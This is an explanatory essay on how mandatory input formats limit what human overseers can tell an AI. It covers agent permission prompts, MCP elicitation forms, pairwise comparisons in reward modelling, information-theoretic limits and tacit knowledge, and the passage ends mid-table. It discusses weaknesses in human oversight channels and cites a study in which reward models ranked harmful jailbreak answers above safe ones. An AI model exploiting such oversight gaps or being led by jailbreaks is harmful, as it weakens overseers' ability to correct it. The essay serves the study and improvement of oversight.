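# How Mandatory Input Formats Limit What Human Overseers Can Tell an AI

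## What a mandatory input format is and where AI systems impose one

A mandatory input format is a fixed form that a person's input must take before a computer system will accept it. Tax returns and customer surveys have long worked this way. Many of the channels people use to correct an artificial intelligence (AI) system while training or supervising it also accept only a choice, a score or a filled-in field.

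Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to tidy up a company's database. After an hour, the agent proposes deleting a table of old customer records that no program has read for a year, and a prompt offers three buttons: allow once, always allow, and reject. The engineer remembers somebody in finance mentioning an audit in the spring, which might involve the table. Choosing either "allow" button would overstate her confidence, but the clean-up is probably fine, and rejecting it might lead the agent to leave all old tables alone. She would tell a colleague, "Hold on, something about this bothers me, ask finance first." None of the buttons lets her say that, but she presses one anyway.

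### Basic terms

The engineer is an overseer, meaning someone whose judgement others rely on to train, correct, approve or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Its examples of intervention include correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision and retraining the system. A reject button is enough to halt a process, but flagging a case or escalating a decision is hard without some way to tell the next person what the problem is.

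A structured field is a form field that accepts only a set type of answer, such as a number, a date or an option from a list. Free text is an answer in the person's own words. A schema is a machine-readable description of a form's fields and what each one accepts. Some lists end with a residual option, such as "other", "unsure" or "none of these", for answers the list does not cover, but the engineer's prompt did not include one.

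Elicitation means drawing out what a person wants or knows. This is hard because much of what people know is tacit knowledge, which they use without stating and sometimes could not readily state if asked. The engineer's unease about the table is partly tacit knowledge.

### How human feedback changes a model

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it helpful or safe, so developers then collect human judgements of its answers. Most commonly, a rater reads a request and two answers and marks the better one. This format, called a pairwise comparison, records only which answer the rater judged better.

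Developers then use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model whose job is to give any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

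In the last step, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the original model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for changing too much. No person reads most of these answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Developers also train on feedback from other AI systems and on tasks that a program can check. But wherever they use human comparisons, they record each one as a single choice.

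A rater who picks A because B had a wrong date leaves the same record as a rater who picks A because B was condescending. The reward model can recover some of these reasons. If raters repeatedly reject condescending answers, the pattern will show up in the scores even though nobody stated the reason, but one rater's worry about a single answer leaves no such pattern.

The engineer's click on an approval prompt determines whether one table is deleted, and it does not have to become training data. If the available buttons don't match the engineer's concern, the mismatch affects only that decision. In training, the same mismatch can influence every later answer if many raters share it.

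### The formats in use in 2026

Training feedback mostly consists of pairwise comparisons or ratings, such as a helpfulness score from 1 to 7. Chat products also put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, sometimes with a comment box.

Agents have introduced a second family of formats, because an agent that can delete files needs a way to ask permission first. The simplest is the approve-or-deny prompt, though its designs vary in what they let a person send back. The Agent Client Protocol is a standard that connects coding agents to the editors and other programs people run them from. Its *Tool Calls* page defines a permission request in which the agent supplies a list of options, each of one of four kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always. The response is the identifier of the chosen option, or "cancelled" if the person has stopped the whole exchange. The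 definition includes no field for a comment. It also lets the client (the program on the person's side) allow or reject requests automatically according to the user's settings, so a logged approval doesn't necessarily mean a person considered that request.

Products can narrow the choice further. In the feature request *ACP*, a user of the command-line version of Cursor, a coding tool, pointed out that its prompt offered only three of the four kinds. "Reject always" was missing, so people had to reject every use of a tool they did not want.

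Other companies let people give a reason for their decision. OpenAI's *Class* reference page for the Ruby programming language describes an approval response with a yes-or-no field and an optional field for the reason. In Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*, a developer can attach an optional message to a denial, and the agent receives it and can adjust its approach. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes the fullest set of responses in its guide for developers who build on its agent software. A person can approve an action, approve it with changes, approve it and have the software remember the decision, reject it with an explanation, or propose an alternative. A developer can also let people send a new instruction while the agent works.

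The application's developer decides how much of this reaches the overseer. Anthropic's sample code asks for "y" or "n" and treats anything other than "y" as a denial, even if an engineer types "yes, but keep the audit tables". The guide suggests a richer interface for real products, and misreading the engineer's answer as a denial is safer than misreading it as unconditional approval. Still, the underlying software could have passed on the whole sentence.

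Agents also ask people multiple-choice questions. In Anthropic's version, Claude writes the questions and the options, in batches of one to four questions with two to four options each. The application's developer cannot add questions to the batch. The guide says the predefined options "won't always cover what users want" and recommends that developers add an "Other" choice that accepts typed text. The complete sample program accepts typed answers, including "i don't know". A separate field holds a general reply from a person who dismisses the questions, but only if the developer's interface lets them write one. Snowflake's coding agent has a question tool with the same name and multiple-choice design.

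The last format is the typed form, which a tool uses to collect several pieces of information at once, each with a specified type.

### Form-mode elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The most widely shared design for such forms is part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The person uses a client, such as a chat application or a code editor, and the tool sits behind a server, such as a program that manages a company's databases. MCP's main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That figure gives only a rough idea of how widely the form design is used, because it counts copies of code, and a client can use MCP without supporting forms.

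An exchange begins when the agent calls a tool and the server needs input from the person. Instead of a result, the server returns a request for input, with a message for the person and a schema. The client shows the person a form built from the schema. Once the person answers, the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gave two intended uses: confirming the cost of a new project before the tool creates it, and confirming a query that would delete data, which is very nearly the engineer's case.

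The schema must be flat, meaning one list of fields with no field inside another. The current Model Context Protocol specification permits four types:

- a string, which is text, and which the server can require to be an e-mail address, a web address, a date or a date with a time;
- a number;
- a boolean, which is true or false;
- an enum, which is a choice of one or several options from a list.

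A server can make fields compulsory and limit what they accept. The examples in the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* page include a text field of 3 to 50 characters and a number field from 0 to 100. Any field can have a default value, which clients that support defaults should fill in before the person sees the form.

The client should then validate the answers against the schema before sending them, and the server should validate them again on arrival. In the project's Python code, reproduced on the Model Context Protocol's *elicitation* page, a submitted form that does not match the schema raises an error, and the tool gets no answer.

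The person can respond in three ways. "Accept" submits the form. "Decline" is an explicit refusal. "Cancel" covers everything else: closing the window, clicking outside it, pressing Escape, or a browser that failed to load. The server therefore receives the same response when an overseer backs away because she is unsure as it does when there is a technical fault. The specification advises servers to handle a decline with steps such as offering alternatives, and a cancellation with steps such as asking again later.

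A refusal has no standard place for a reason. The main text of the specification describes the content of a declined or cancelled form as "typically omitted". The definitions in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, which the project generates from the protocol's formal schema, are stricter and include content only when the action is "accept". The project's PHP library has the same note. The Python code passes the tool a declined result containing only the word "decline", so any explanation a client attached would be lost at that step. A server must therefore choose any alternative without information about what was wrong with the original.

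The specification's stated reason for keeping forms this simple has changed. The June 2025 version restricted the schema "to simplify implementation for clients" (Model Context Protocol, 2025), while the current text keeps the restriction to simplify the "client user experience". Both aims are sensible, but the restriction limits an overseer with more than one objection, because a flat form cannot hold a variable-length list of concerns with a severity and an explanation for each. The Agent Client Protocol's proposal to adopt nearly the same forms also rules out conditional validation, so a form cannot require a reason only when the answer is no.

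MCP forms can carry objections, because they allow string fields. The database tool's developer could offer "delete", "keep" and "not sure", with a text field underneath for other considerations, and the engineer could then explain herself at whatever length the field permits. She would have to "accept" the form to do this, because accepting means submitting. Many clients also have a chat box where she can type her worry, but that message goes to the model and reaches the server only if the model passes it on. How much an overseer can convey therefore depends on how each form is built, which the protocol leaves to the people who build the tools.

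### Why formats exist

A person or an automated system has to convert a paragraph of criticism into a number, a label or a rewritten answer before a standard training procedure can use it. The formula for pairwise comparisons, for example, works because each record is a plain choice between A and B.

Software also needs predictable input. A database tool can act on "true" directly, but it needs a language model to interpret "probably, but check with finance", and the interpretation may be wrong. According to the Agent Client Protocol's proposal, without a standard, agents put their questions into ordinary text, clients had no uniform way to recognise them, and people got a different experience with each agent. With forms, a client can check answers before sending them and can offer keyboard shortcuts and accessibility features.

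Answers must also be comparable. A developer with two hundred ratings of the same output can average them, measure how much the raters disagree, and see whether the next version does better. If the raters write short essays instead, someone has to code them into categories or scores before the developer can do any of this. That coding is also a structured format, applied later by someone other than the rater.

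Restricting people's choices can improve their decisions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues review one such line of work in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). A classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) proposes a small set of categories that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has more than one category, the case goes to a person. For certain tasks, human and machine together were more accurate when the person could pick only from the proposed set. That result depends on the statistical guarantee, and there is no such guarantee that "allow once", "always allow" and "reject" include the right answer to an agent's request.

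### Five points at which content can be lost

Between the engineer's unease and a decision that takes it into account, there are five places where it can drop out.

1. The format has no room for the content. The prompt offers three buttons and no text field, so even a perfectly clear warning about the audit cannot get through. How much a comparison, a rating or a form can hold is a matter of arithmetic.
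2. The person cannot state the content. Give the engineer an empty text box and she may still leave it blank, because all she has is a half-remembered remark and a feeling that the timing is odd.
3. The listed options redirect the answer. Faced with "delete", "archive" and "keep", she starts to think about storage and picks "archive". The audit, which was her actual concern, never comes up. A default value that the client has already filled in can do the same.
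4. The system misreads the answer. Her "yes, but" counts as a no, her Escape key counts as a failed page, or a reward model attributes her choice to the length of an answer when she was objecting to its tone.
5. The system records the content and then nobody uses it. She writes a careful note, the software stores it, and the person or program that decides looks only at the approval rate.

The points call for different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one. A comment box gives overseers room that the format lacks, but it does little for an overseer who cannot find the words. If nobody reads the comments, it may make matters worse by giving the impression that someone has listened. Sterz and colleagues describe an extreme form of this last problem. They hold that effective oversight requires causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and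 they call choices that only seem to provide it "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting in which people by default disregard what the overseer does.

Some overseers also fall into the habit of approving whatever appears, so a log full of approvals is weak evidence that the buttons let people express what they thought.

### What would show that the loss is systematic

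Every record leaves something out, often on purpose. A form that drops small talk and keeps the facts works as intended. A more serious problem is that formats may repeatedly drop the same kinds of content, including unspoken concerns, objections and context.

To find out, a researcher needs the same people's structured and free accounts of the same events. Someone then sorts the contents of both by type, for example into facts, objections, doubts and background. For each type the loss is

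loss = 1 − (items in both accounts) / (items in the free account)

In an invented example, forty overseers write free-form accounts that contain 200 factual statements and 50 objections. Their completed forms preserve 160 of the facts and 10 of the objections, so they lose 20% of the facts and 80% of the objections. If a similar gap recurs with other people and other forms, the loss is systematic. A form that dropped 32% of each type would also lose 80 items in total, but it would not favour facts over objections.

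A researcher comparing forms with free writing should have the same people do both, because two separate groups may have had different things to report. Half should start with the free account, since the form's questions will shape whatever people write after it. The researcher should also count what appears only on the form, because a required question about backups may bring out a fact that nobody would have volunteered. Incident reports are a convenient source, since many already contain coded fields next to a narrative, the reporter's free-text account of what happened.

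Even a careful comparison of the two accounts can miss two problems. The formula does not count a worry that the engineer could not express in either account. The accounts may also match perfectly when the organisation stores the notes and then ignores them. To detect this, a researcher would have to follow the notes to the decision and see whether they changed it.

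## How much information a comparison, a rating or a form can carry

Information theory measures the content of a message in bits. One bit can distinguish between two equally likely possibilities, two bits between four, and n bits between 2^n. A field with k options can record only k different answers, so it carries at most log2(k) bits.

| Format | Possible records | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
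| Comparison of two answers, or approve/deny | 2 | 1 bit |
| Allow once, always allow, reject | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Four questions, each with one choice from four options | 256 | 8 bits |
| 50 characters of text, using 26 letters and a space | about 4 × 10^71 | 238 bits |

These figures are ceilings, which a field reaches only if people use every option equally often. If they choose option i with probability p_i, the average content of an answer is

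H = −Σ p_i log2(p_i)

An engineer who approves 95% of an agent's requests conveys about 0.29 bits per click, because anyone could have predicted most of the clicks.

Suppose an overseer might object to a deletion for any of sixteen equally likely reasons. Identifying the reason takes four bits, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Even if the overseer and the reader had agreed on a code beforehand, the two possible answers would let the reader identify the right reason in at most 2 of the 16 cases.

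### Why later processing cannot restore the rest

One engineer rejects an AI agent's proposed deletion because of an audit. Another rejects the same deletion because the agent has confused two tables with similar names. The first wants the agent to ask finance, and the second wants it to check the name, but both send "reject". A program that reads only those records has to treat the two engineers alike. A language model could write a plausible reason for each rejection, but it would have no basis for giving the two engineers different ones. If the model can also read the company calendar, it may guess that there is an audit, but it gets that information from the calendar.

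The general rule is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies it to the path from a person's values (U) to their judgement of a case (H) and then to the recorded answer (Y):

I(U;Y) ≤ min( I(U;H), I(H;Y) )

Here I(U;Y) is the number of bits that the recorded answer carries about the person's values. The same rule applies to every later step, including training a reward model on the answers.

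The narrower of the two steps sets the limit, and that may not be the format. Based on general research in cognitive science, Cao thinks the bottleneck is usually the person's own judgement. If that is right, a longer form helps only when people have already formed a judgement that the shorter form cannot record. The two engineers who rejected the deletion have formed one, but someone with only a vague sense of unease may not have.

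### How often one label covers different reasons

The information a label leaves out is easiest to measure where people also explain their choice. Such data exist for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the explanations in two datasets into eight kinds of reasoning and measured how much annotators overlapped in the kinds they used, on a scale from 0 to 1. When four annotators all chose the same label, the overlap averaged 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in the other. In the second dataset it was still 0.54 when they used three different labels, so agreement on the label was a poor guide to agreement on the reason.

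*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the same annotators' answers on two versions of this task, one based on a text and the other on a picture. The researchers took 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had shifted between versions and compared 850 pairs of explanations. Annotators kept both their label and their reason in 234 pairs. In another 157 they kept the label but changed the reason, so the reason had changed for about 40% of the unchanged labels. The rate is probably lower for items on which the pattern of disagreement did not shift.

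Judging sentences is very different from approving deletions, so these percentages should not be applied to AI oversight. But like overseers, the annotators were choosing from a short list that could not show the reasons for their choices.

### From choices to scores

Training a reward model means running the Bradley–Terry formula backwards, from people's choices to the gap between two scores. If a share p of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is

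r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

When people choose A 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41. At 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. The gap measures how consistently people choose A, but developers use it as if it measured how much better A is.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and that nearly everyone also prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. Because the shares are almost equal, the formula assigns almost equal gaps. Real datasets usually hold only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no share to calculate and the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

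The difference between consistency and strength can reverse a result. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of benefit, 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone picks the answer they prefer. The fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so A gets the higher score. The average benefit of choosing A over B is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

so people would on average be much better off with B.

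Suppose instead that the 40% prefer B by only 0.1 units. The average becomes 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 in favour of A, but every recorded choice is the same as before. With a million more comparisons, we could estimate the 0.41 more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which of the two populations had answered.

In practice people hesitate and make mistakes, so their choices reveal a little about how strong their preferences are. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people who prefer A by 1 unit choose it only 73% of the time, while people who prefer B by 10 units almost never choose A. The share for A then drops to about 44%, and B gets the higher score. This only helps when preferences are fairly weak, because someone who prefers B by 10 units and someone who prefers it by 100 will both choose B practically every time.

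The same problem arises with a single overseer who has to weigh one task against another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which response is better can always find the model a developer likes best. In their proof, one model responds better to the first of two requests, and another model responds better to the second. Two developers can agree on both comparisons and still prefer different models, because one cares more about the first request and the other about the second. The developers would provide identical data, so the method must fail one of them.

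### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's feedback but does not reach the reward model. Hidden context can include who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what they knew about the case. In the 60/40 example, it is the group each person belongs to.

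Their main theorem describes what standard training does with such data. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals it beats. For an answer a in a set of N answers, the version in the theorem is

BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Each term is the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks a over b. The size of a win never enters the formula.

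The Borda count can favour an answer that few people like much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| Benefit to | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

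If everyone picks the summary they prefer, the medium summary beats both the short and the long one by two groups to one. It wins the Borda count even though its average benefit is the lowest of the three. Shirali and colleagues assume that people choose with some randomness, which makes medium's lead much smaller but does not remove it. They also show that the ranking of two answers can depend on how often a third one appears in the comparisons. In one of their examples, raising the third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

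Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money.

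Comparisons still rank answers correctly by average benefit if hidden context scatters people's benefits around the average in the same pattern for every answer, so ordinary noise does little harm. The risk is greatest when an answer matters enormously to a few people and slightly to everyone else, as is the case with many safety objections. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to people who choose with some randomness, as long as the records are anonymous.

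Average benefit may not be the right target. Adding up benefits assumes that one person's unit of benefit is worth the same as another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a developer who wants to give strong objections extra weight needs some record of how strong they are.

Their remedy is distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that something outside the data may have influenced the choices.

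They tested it on a mix of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which was which. They then looked at jailbreaks, requests designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. The version with evenly spaced scores did so for 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their score range. It judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. These figures come from 2023 and are weak evidence of how easily current models can be tricked. The range also shows only that something is missing, so somebody still has to find out what it is.

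*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between people as a measure of risk when a system chooses what to say. The method generates several candidate answers and marks down those on which people are likely to differ. It reduced disagreement and the number of very poor outcomes while keeping average quality competitive. When several human ratings are not available, the method has to estimate disagreement from variation in a reward model's scores.

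### What lies behind a split vote

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often annotators disagree in two datasets that developers use for training. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone's preference was slight or tied. 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

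The researchers then read samples of these pairs to work out why people had disagreed. More than one reason could apply to the same pair.

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
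| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

One MultiPref request was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers differed mainly in length. Another was for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there were none. If annotators split evenly on both comparisons, the two records would be the same, although only the pet comparison involves a possible harm.

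The researchers inferred the reasons in the table by reading the answers afterwards, which is a workable but uncertain way to find out what annotators had in mind. When three researchers independently classified the same pairs, their agreement was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Not every vote in a split reflects a considered view, since an unsure annotator may have had to pick something.

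Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs that people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Standard models, which give a single score, did slightly worse than chance, while models that predicted a range of scores did somewhat better than chance. Most of the models they trained were built on Llama 3, which is now several generations old, so these results are best read as findings about older models.

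The format had captured useful information about the annotators' disagreement, but later processing discarded it. The earlier public releases of both datasets contained only combined judgements, and HelpSteer2's developers had removed the pairs with high disagreement. Developers can avoid this loss by keeping each person's answer, which requires no extra work from the annotators.

### What more answers in the same format can recover

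Each comparison carries at most one bit, but a developer can collect many of them, and a hundred comparisons can carry up to a hundred bits. For example, eight answers can be ranked in 40,320 orders. Identifying one order takes 15.3 bits, and a consistent person can do it with 16 well-chosen comparisons.

How much an AI can learn from comparisons depends heavily on which pairs people compare. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that learning is more efficient when people have clear preferences and when the comparisons link the answers together. If we know only that A beats B and C beats D, we can't tell whether A is better than D. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, point out that adding a comparison in which B beats C suggests that A is better than D, although nobody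 has compared them.

Many choices taken together can also reveal reasons that people share. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of common preferences accounts for much of the variation in binary ratings, and uses those preferences to adapt models to individual users. A developer can isolate one reason, such as tone, by showing raters two answers that differ only in that respect.

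Some information is lost because of the Bradley–Terry formula, not the comparisons. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training settles on the closest pattern the formula allows, which here gives all three equal scores and predicts an even split for each pair. The cycle is still in the data, and a different model could represent it.

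Knowing which answers came from the same person helps too. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each annotator are enough to estimate how much people differ, which is impossible with anonymous records. This allows an approximate but incomplete correction towards average benefit.

Cao is more pessimistic, concluding that collecting more labels cannot reduce error below a certain level while the amount of information each answer can carry stays fixed. The proof applies to a learner who receives one answer about each new target. This fits the engineer's situation well, because she is worried about one table and one audit. The proof does not rule out learning about a preference that thousands of answers have in common.

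### What takes a different format

Comparisons cannot show whether any answer is good enough. They depend only on the gaps between scores, and adding 10 to every score leaves those gaps unchanged. Pukdee and colleagues note that the data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant. If an agent offers two plans and both would destroy records the company needs, a comparison still produces a winner. More comparisons between bad plans would not reveal the problem, but a rating or a "neither" button could.

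A structured field can also record how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In a test where people could also say which of two simplified models they preferred overall, training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for comparisons alone. Training a real language model on the amounts improved its results on important requests but worsened them on matters of style. The payments were hypothetical and the model was small, but the experiment shows that a number field can capture some information that a two-way choice leaves out.

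Ratings and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. Ratings are quick but rough, because people use scales differently and often give many good answers the same top mark. Comparisons are better at separating answers of similar quality. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated both formats and found that either one recovers the true scores given enough data. Mixing them did not help in the simplest setting, but it did when comparisons took more effort than ratings, when the top items mattered most, and when early ratings determined which items to compare. In one such simulation, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with both. The simulated people answered according to a formula and had no reasons to explain, so the results apply only to recovering scores.

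Goldberger and Rudi similarly recommend choosing the best few candidates from a large pool by starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and moving to comparisons as the leaders emerge. They also defend simple formats, arguing that evaluators often lack the time or ability to give more sophisticated feedback.

A button that stops an agent also conveys limited information. *MAVRL* (2026) combines ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals in a small simulated world made of squares. Stop signals identified the places to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead. Demonstrations showed good routes but left large areas unexplored. The system closely reconstructed the true rewards when it used all four kinds of feedback together.

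None of these combinations can express "ask finance first". An overseer can say that only if the form has a text field or an option written in advance. Developers can train on written feedback as well as read it. But the 238 bits in the first table are the capacity of a 50-character field, and most of that capacity would go to distinguishing meaningless strings of letters. An overseer may also type "looks wrong" without saying what is wrong. *In the Eye of the Beholder* reports that some annotators' explanations were too short or too general to classify.

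## Why people struggle to put what they know into required fields

An overseer who typed "looks wrong" into a 50-character field had room for "Ask finance about the spring audit first", which takes 40 characters. Perhaps she never connected her unease with the audit, or thought the audit too obvious to mention. Requirements engineering, the work of finding out what a system must do, has a long literature on this problem because customers often leave out things that developers later find they need.

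### Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi developed the standard account of tacit knowledge. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist has focal awareness of the ride as a whole and subsidiary awareness of the many small movements she relies on, which she notices only through what they contribute to the ride. People can describe what they attend to but know only vaguely, or not at all, what they rely on.

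Switching attention to the details can also spoil the performance. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. The word "table" stops meaning anything if you repeat it twenty times while concentrating on your lips and tongue.

Polanyi thought a doctor recognises a disease in the same way a witness recognises a face. In his day, British police built likenesses of suspects from 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. If we divide the slides evenly among five features, they make about 16 billion different faces, more than the number of people alive. Even so, the police could treat the finished picture only as one clue among others. The kit was much like a form with five required drop-down lists. It offered plenty of combinations, but witnesses do not remember a face as five separate choices.

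Polanyi adds that a witness who fails to recognise someone in a photograph may still pick the same person out of an identity parade. This counts in favour of pairwise comparisons, because they only require a rater to recognise a good answer, which she may be able to do even if she could never describe one.

Some tacit knowledge can be put into words. In experiments that Polanyi cites, people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once somebody had pointed out the right ones, people could observe them easily. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Zappavigna (2007) argues that Polanyi underrates speech. She hypothesizes that people do express tacit knowledge, through grammatical patterns they use without noticing, and she piloted an interview method that targets those patterns. For instance, if an engineer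 says "those tables get checked", an interviewer can ask who checks them, whereas a ticked box gives the interviewer no wording to ask about.

### Four ways to miss the same requirement

Requirements engineers use "tacit" more broadly than Polanyi did. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown knowns*, list four reasons a customer may not share what she knows with an analyst, the person who works out the requirements. She may withhold it for her own advantage, fail to see its value, try to explain it without success, or not realise that she has it. An overseer who keeps quiet to avoid annoying her manager also belongs on this list, and help with wording would not solve her problem.

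Gervasi and other colleagues later developed a framework that combines what the customer knows with what the analyst knows. Suppose a finance manager orders a tool for tidying up databases and never mentions that it must keep any record an auditor may want. Her omission could belong to any of four classes:

| Class | Customer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Knows the rule and assumes the analyst does too | Knows it from an earlier project and writes it down |
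| Known unknown | Knows the rule | Knows that companies have rules about keeping records, so asks for this one |
| Unknown known | Knows the rule but sees no connection with a tidying tool | Has no idea that there is anything to ask |
| Unknown unknown | Has not heard of the rule | Has not heard of it either |

A required field is a question that a designer thought of in advance, so it works well for known unknowns. The finance manager could answer "How long must you keep these records?" in seconds, but a designer who doesn't suspect that a rule exists won't add the field. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, compared the usual techniques using expert judgement rather than measurements, and recommended open-ended interview questions for unknown knowns. They thought observing people at work could also uncover them, though partly by luck, and they saw limited potential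 in workshops and prototypes.

When DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, replaced the software its inspectors use, its developers held a three-day workshop with 50 of these inspectors, called surveyors, and tested designs with them every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns* (2023), Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues interviewed developers and surveyors, then spent more than 80 hours watching surveyors work. Minutes after boarding one ship, a surveyor decided, without a prompt from his checklist or software, to check all the lights certified for use near explosive gases, and he went on to find numerous other problems. Surveyors notice clues such as the freshness of the paint, the tidiness of the deck and signs of stress in the crew, but this surveyor could describe what prompted him only as a "gut feeling", which he said took years of experience to learn.

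DNV's old checklists had marked new items in red, but a later system dropped the feature, so surveyors had to search through menus to find out what was new. The feature is easy to describe, so its loss had little to do with the limits of language. The surveyors blamed the developers' poor understanding of their work.

Sporsem and colleagues also noticed that surveyors simplified their work when describing it in interviews. On board, they could start from the situation in front of them and explain it in more detail. An approval prompt has the same advantage because the overseer sees it while the case is still on her screen. The DNV study covers one company and includes no count of the requirements each method found, so we cannot infer from it how common such gaps are.

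### How misunderstandings bring out unstated knowledge

An analyst can discover an unknown known by failing to understand something a customer says. For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi simulated 34 interviews, with Ferrari always playing the analyst. Seven software engineers and eleven experts in fields such as art history, health care and agronomy played the customers. Each brought one or more ideas for a software product and discussed them freely, without prepared questions. From the notes and recordings, the researchers extracted 232 remarks that the analyst found ambiguous, or nearly seven per interview.

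In their model, an analyst understands a remark in two steps. He has to find a meaning for it, and that meaning has to fit what he already believes about the product's goals, its other requirements, its likely design and the customer's field. Either step can fail. When an art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", the analyst didn't know the term. Another customer wanted a system to show both how long he had to wait for a bus and where the bus was. The analyst understood the words but could not see why anyone who knew the waiting time would need the position. The analyst asked, and the customer explained that he might want to travel some other way if the bus was stuck in traffic, a goal he had not mentioned before.

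Sometimes the analyst settled on a wrong meaning without noticing. A mother asked for an automatic baby swing that could change its movement, and he assumed she meant its speed. He learned she meant its direction only when she described the controls.

The researchers then worked out what each ambiguity had brought to light:

| What came to light | Interviews with software engineers | Interviews with other experts |
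|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement | 59% | 15% |
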